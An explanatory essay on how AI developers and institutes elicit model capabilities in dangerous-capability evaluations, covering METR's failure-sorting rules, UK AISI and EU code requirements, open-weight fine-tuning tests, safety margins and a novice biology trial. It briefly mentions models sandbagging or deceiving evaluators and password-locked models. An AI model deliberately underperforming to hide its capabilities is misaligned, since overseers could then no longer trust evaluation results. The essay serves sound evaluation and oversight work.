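Evaluators then read the records of failed runs and sort the failures into three groups. A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, such as when a bug cuts off the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. A real failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR calls the remaining group tradeoffs, because a fix that helps on one task may hurt on another. For example, an agent might check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but checking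 less might cause mistakes on other tasks.

Under METR's guidelines, spurious failures tend to recur in the same direction, and an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct them. For example, an agent that keeps giving up with most of its tokens unspent has a spurious problem, while one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a plan will need has a real one. To avoid supplying the answer, evaluators may add a fact to the prompt only if it would help on all tasks, such as today's date. If an agent needs a hint about one particular task, that counts as a real failure.

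On the development set, evaluators fix the spurious failures and try to reduce the others. They can stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important causes if new types keep appearing. On the test set, they can handle a spurious failure by fixing it and rerunning the task, correcting the mistake and continuing, or counting the run as a success. They leave real failures as they are. They may fix tradeoffs in the same way as spurious failures, or leave them alone if they have already tried to reduce them on the development set.

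The final score therefore depends on how evaluators sort the failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 test runs, and the evaluators count 20 of the failures as successes because they consider them spurious. They report a score of 60%. If ten of those 20 failures were real, the correct score is 50%. If the evaluators also missed ten spurious failures among the other 40, the two errors cancel out and 60% is correct.

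A developer that wants a low score could wrongly dismiss successes as spurious. METR therefore allows evaluators to alter and rerun a task the model has completed only if there is a clear bug, or if new human attempts show that the task has become much easier. It also recommends that a third party read the records. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. They need not rule out that another team could find such an improvement by trying a hundred strategies.

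METR acknowledged that the procedure was tentative. It had not yet used the procedure in a full evaluation or confirmed by experiment that the three groups of failures behave as described. It suggested, but did not require, checking the procedure on a password-locked model. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 model, ten days were not enough to resolve the spurious failures, and it could not confidently give an upper limit on what the model could do.

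METR's accompanying example protocol also says that evaluators should budget at least twice as much for computation on each task as it would cost to pay a person to do it. If a task takes an expert eight hours at $100 an hour, the budget is at least $1,600, enough for about 160 of AISI's 50-million-token attempts at computer-security tasks at roughly $10 each.

The protocol also puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is below a danger threshold. If evaluators need 95% confidence in that claim and the confidence interval includes the threshold, they must run more tests or treat the model as above it, even if the result is inconclusive only because the test was small.

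### The UK institute's protocol

UK AISI treats elicitation more as a scientific experiment than METR does. Its protocol is a checklist that several of its teams share. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data out of development. They report methods that failed as well as those that worked, which prevents duplicated effort and reduces the selective reporting that distorts published reversals.

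The checklist also covers prompt and scaffold design. Researchers fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. The institute acknowledges that part of elicitation is a craft and treats its advice on that part as evolving norms. A checklist can therefore show that a team took certain steps, but a more inventive team might still have drawn more out of the model.

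METR's method depends on reading transcripts of test runs. UK AISI's tests of AI agents produce thousands of transcripts, according to its *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), and reading them becomes difficult at that scale. The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* also recommends looking through transcripts, to find out how common spurious failures are. It advises allowing many attempts when a real attacker could make them, and treats further training on similar tasks as a bonus, whereas METR considers basic fine-tuning part of the minimum.

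### The European code of practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) contains the most detailed public rules. It covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Independent experts wrote the code, and signing it is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

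The code defines elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model so that evaluators can measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, including sandbagging. The code's examples include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and changing the amount of computation, the scaffold and the tools. At a minimum, elicitation must match what the relevant misusers could do and how people are expected to use the model, for instance with equivalent tools.

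Evaluation teams must also have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures. The code is less exact about resources. It calls for enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough engineers to find bugs and refusals that would lower the score. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations but sets no minimum number of tokens or attempts.

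Requiring elicitation to match what relevant misusers could do comes close to defining which methods are admissible, but companies still have a lot of discretion. Each signatory develops its own risk scenarios and so helps decide which misusers are relevant. If a company's scenario involves only amateurs, its elicitation has to match only what amateurs could do. The requirement to use state-of-the-art techniques limits this discretion, although people may disagree about what the state of the art is.

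The code is much more specific about security, where it describes an outside threat as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. If "several months" means four months of 20 working days each, that group has 800 person-days. A test team limited to 20 business days would need 40 people to match that. The code does not apply this description to elicitation, but the comparison suggests how much effort it could take to match a serious adversary.

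### Company frameworks and American guidance

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 similarly calls for tests that approximate what the adversary in OpenAI's threat model could extract from a model. The tests therefore use the model's most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and the best available scaffolds. OpenAI adjusts the methods to the access it expects people to have, so it adds fine-tuning if it plans to publish the weights.

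In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, Anthropic assumed that attackers might steal a model's weights or get around its refusals. It therefore tested models without the safety training that could hide a capability. It committed to at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and reducing refusals, and to considering the scaffolds and expert prompts a realistic attacker could use. The policy also called for a new assessment once six months' worth of elicitation improvements had accumulated.

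In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test models with suitable scaffolds and other additions, so that the tests would also cover the systems people were likely to build with them. The admissible methods therefore depend on likely products rather than on a particular attacker. None of these three documents sets a fixed number of tokens, attempts or working days, so two companies could follow the same principle with very different amounts of effort.

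Developers' published results show some of the variety in elicitation methods. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers report with the European code's rules on elicitation. The reported practices include flexible token limits in computer-security tests and scores over five attempts in some weapons-related tests. These details help readers work out which methods a developer allowed, but they don't explain why five attempts should be enough.

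In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance and cannot require companies to use a particular method. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that mostly excludes AI agents. For scaffolds and isolated test environments, it refers evaluators to NIST AI 800-2 and METR's protocol, among others. A document from one company may therefore influence an American test more than any official guidance does.

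### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the hardware can fine-tune it, and the developer can no longer add safeguards or withdraw it. The admissible methods for testing a claim about misuse therefore have to include training that a capable attacker could afford. A refusal in an ordinary test is very weak evidence that the model lacks a capability, since fine-tuning often recovers hidden capabilities with only a few examples.

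OpenAI tried to test for this before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company made gpt-oss as capable as it could in biology and computer security. For biology, it used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For computer security, it trained the model as an agent on hacking exercises.

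The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have been slightly more capable in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This negative finding is much stronger than one from prompting, because the experimenters had the weights, expert staff and training infrastructure, which few attackers can match. However, OpenAI was assessing its own product, and its team could use only the training methods of 2025, while anyone with a copy of the weights can apply later ones. A finding about an open-weight model therefore needs a safety margin large enough to last as long as the model remains useful to attackers.

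### Margins for methods that do not exist yet

A safety margin is the gap a developer keeps between a measured score and the level it considers dangerous. The European Commission's code requires signatories to keep one and to account for under-elicitation and improvements made after the test, but it does not specify how large the margin must be.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues expressed the benefit of each technique they studied as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase the original training computation to get the same improvement. Suppose a new scaffold raises a model's score from 40% to 52%, and a model trained with ten times as much computation would also score 52% without the scaffold. The scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is then 10.

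Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques such as tool use, prompting and scaffolding. Most improved performance on the benchmarks they examined by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. UK AISI also describes the gains from elicitation as comparable to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

A developer can turn such a factor into a margin if it knows how scores grow with training computation. If each tenfold increase adds 12 percentage points, as in the example, a 20-fold gain adds 12 × log₁₀ 20, or about 16 points. A model that scores 30% would then reach about 46%, below a danger threshold of 50%. A model that scores 40% would reach about 56%, above the threshold, so its current score would not be reassuring.

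This calculation assumes that future techniques will resemble past ones and that the trend will continue. The 2023 estimates are old, and a single average can be misleading because the gain from a better harness or a larger token budget differs greatly between benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 and HealthBench. Evaluators should therefore base margins on tasks and methods similar to those in the claim.

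METR also measured how much GPT-4 agents had improved from further training and better scaffolds, so that evaluators could roughly predict later gains. It warned that its tasks might have suited those agents unusually well, which would make the estimate too high. But it thought others could probably improve the agents significantly more than it had, especially with access to the weights. It is therefore unclear whether the estimate is too high or too low overall.

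In its 2024 protocol, METR used a very cautious threshold instead of a detailed forecast. If a model's score corresponded to tasks that take people less than an hour, METR judged that the model was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if scaled up as much as fourfold. This threshold is little help with today's strongest models, since METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, a related measure, was 11.3 hours.

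Developers can use a smaller margin if they test more often. Signatories of the European code must usually update their reports to the EU's AI Office on their most capable models at least every six months, and must also do so when new tools or more computation materially change what a model can do. The margin for a closed model then has to last only until the next test. Frequent testing does not help with published weights, because nobody can recall them.

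### Classes chosen to fit the evaluator's budget

Critics can object that these classes are supposed to describe attackers but instead describe what evaluators can afford. METR's work gives this objection some support. Its protocol is meant for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars, and METR describes its elicitation guidelines as an attempt to balance safety against cost. A company that wants to release a model has an even stronger reason to choose a class that is cheap to test and unlikely to reveal a problem.

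Cost can be a legitimate reason to exclude a method. If a method costs $50 million and the people a claim is about could raise at most $1 million, the method has no place in that claim, whether or not the evaluator can afford it. Evaluators can check whether their own budget is setting the limit by asking if the stated class of methods would grow if they had ten times as much money.

Evaluators often cannot match a well-funded attacker, and few tests could ever end if they had to. They can instead state the class of attacker, say how much of it they tested, and use a margin for the rest. They shouldn't narrow the class to fit the test, because that would present a limit on the evaluator's budget as a reassuring claim about the model.

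Choosing the attacker requires judging which risks matter, and people will disagree about that. But once someone specifies the attacker's skills, access and resources, others can check whether that attacker could use a given method. Critics can then dispute the choice of attacker rather than a vague claim that the model is safe.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

A 2025 trial shows how much a negative finding can depend on who does the eliciting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and 81% were undergraduates. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to both language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to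 the internet alone.

All participants received four hours of training in using language models before the researchers divided them into groups. They then worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without instructions or help from staff. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three.

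The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models reducing the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. With so few successes in either group, the trial was too small to show whether language models raised or lowered the success rate.

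They calculated that if language models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, the trial would have missed the effect about 64% of the time. If the models had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17.4%, the trial would still have missed the effect 27% of the time.

The other results lean slightly towards a benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of those with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that language models raise the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers designed this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the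 planned comparison.

Prompting skill may also have limited the results. Some participants used almost no tokens and others up to 1.4 million, and 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and beginners may not have been able to recognise these errors. People who used the models more did not do better in the cell task, but this is only weak evidence that better use would not have helped, because struggling participants may have asked more questions.

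None of this is under-elicitation if the claim is about what beginners can do after four hours of training, because their poor prompts are part of what the trial was meant to measure. But the trial may have badly under-elicited the models if the claim is about what they could contribute with a skilled user. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, or as an estimate of what models could do with additional scaffolds and tools. Their trial and Wallace's experiments with gpt-oss therefore measure different things, though both concern biological misuse.

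With its full scope, the negative finding would read roughly as follows:

Between June and August 2025, 153 adults worked alone in a trial for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and four hours of training in language models. Four of the 77 participants with access to then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, completed three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with internet access alone. Model access did not significantly increase the share who completed the tasks (risk ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), but the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds. It did not test later models, fine-tuned or specialised systems, skilled users, longer periods, or the work of obtaining materials and combining the tasks into one project.

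The trial does not support the simpler summary that AI does not help novices make viruses. The longer summary rules out less, and readers can tell from it which changes would call for a new test. Models and users have both changed since 2025, so the finding is poor evidence about what novices could do with today's systems.

### What a negative finding has to report

The European code already requires much of this information. Signatories must describe how they elicited the model, what access and resources the evaluators had, and how they scored the results. They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol under which evaluators would also register their plans before testing. Registration makes it harder to choose a class or a pass mark after seeing the results.

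The biology trial and the protocols above suggest that a report of a negative finding should state:

1. **The claim.** This includes the task, the pass mark, any later change to it, and whether the claim covers only the methods tried or a wider class. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group.
2. **The model.** Readers need the exact versions, the dates and any safeguards that were switched off. In the trial, GPT-5 became available only on 7 August, about two weeks before the end.
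3. **The people.** The report should say whom the test stands for and how the testers compare with them in prompting skill and knowledge of the subject. If the aim is to learn what the model itself might do, it should say which kinds of underperformance the evaluators tried to remove.
4. **The methods and access.** It should list the prompts, scaffolds, tools and training used, say which tasks the evaluators used to choose them, and explain why they excluded other methods in the class.
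5. **The budget.** It should give the tokens, attempts, hours and money available, and say whether performance was still improving when the test ended.
6. **The treatment of failures.** Evaluators should report how many failures they considered spurious, and the score before and after they corrected them.
7. **The comparison and its uncertainty.** The report needs the result without the model, the number of runs or participants, an interval, and the smallest effect the test would probably have detected.
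8. **The expiry.** It should give the margin for better methods and the events that would require a new test.

Some of these details could help an attacker, especially the methods that came closest to working. Under the code, the AI Office therefore receives the full report, while companies publish a summary when that is needed to assess or reduce the risk. If the public version leaves out the methods or the budget, outside readers can verify very little, so an independent evaluator has to check the full version for them.
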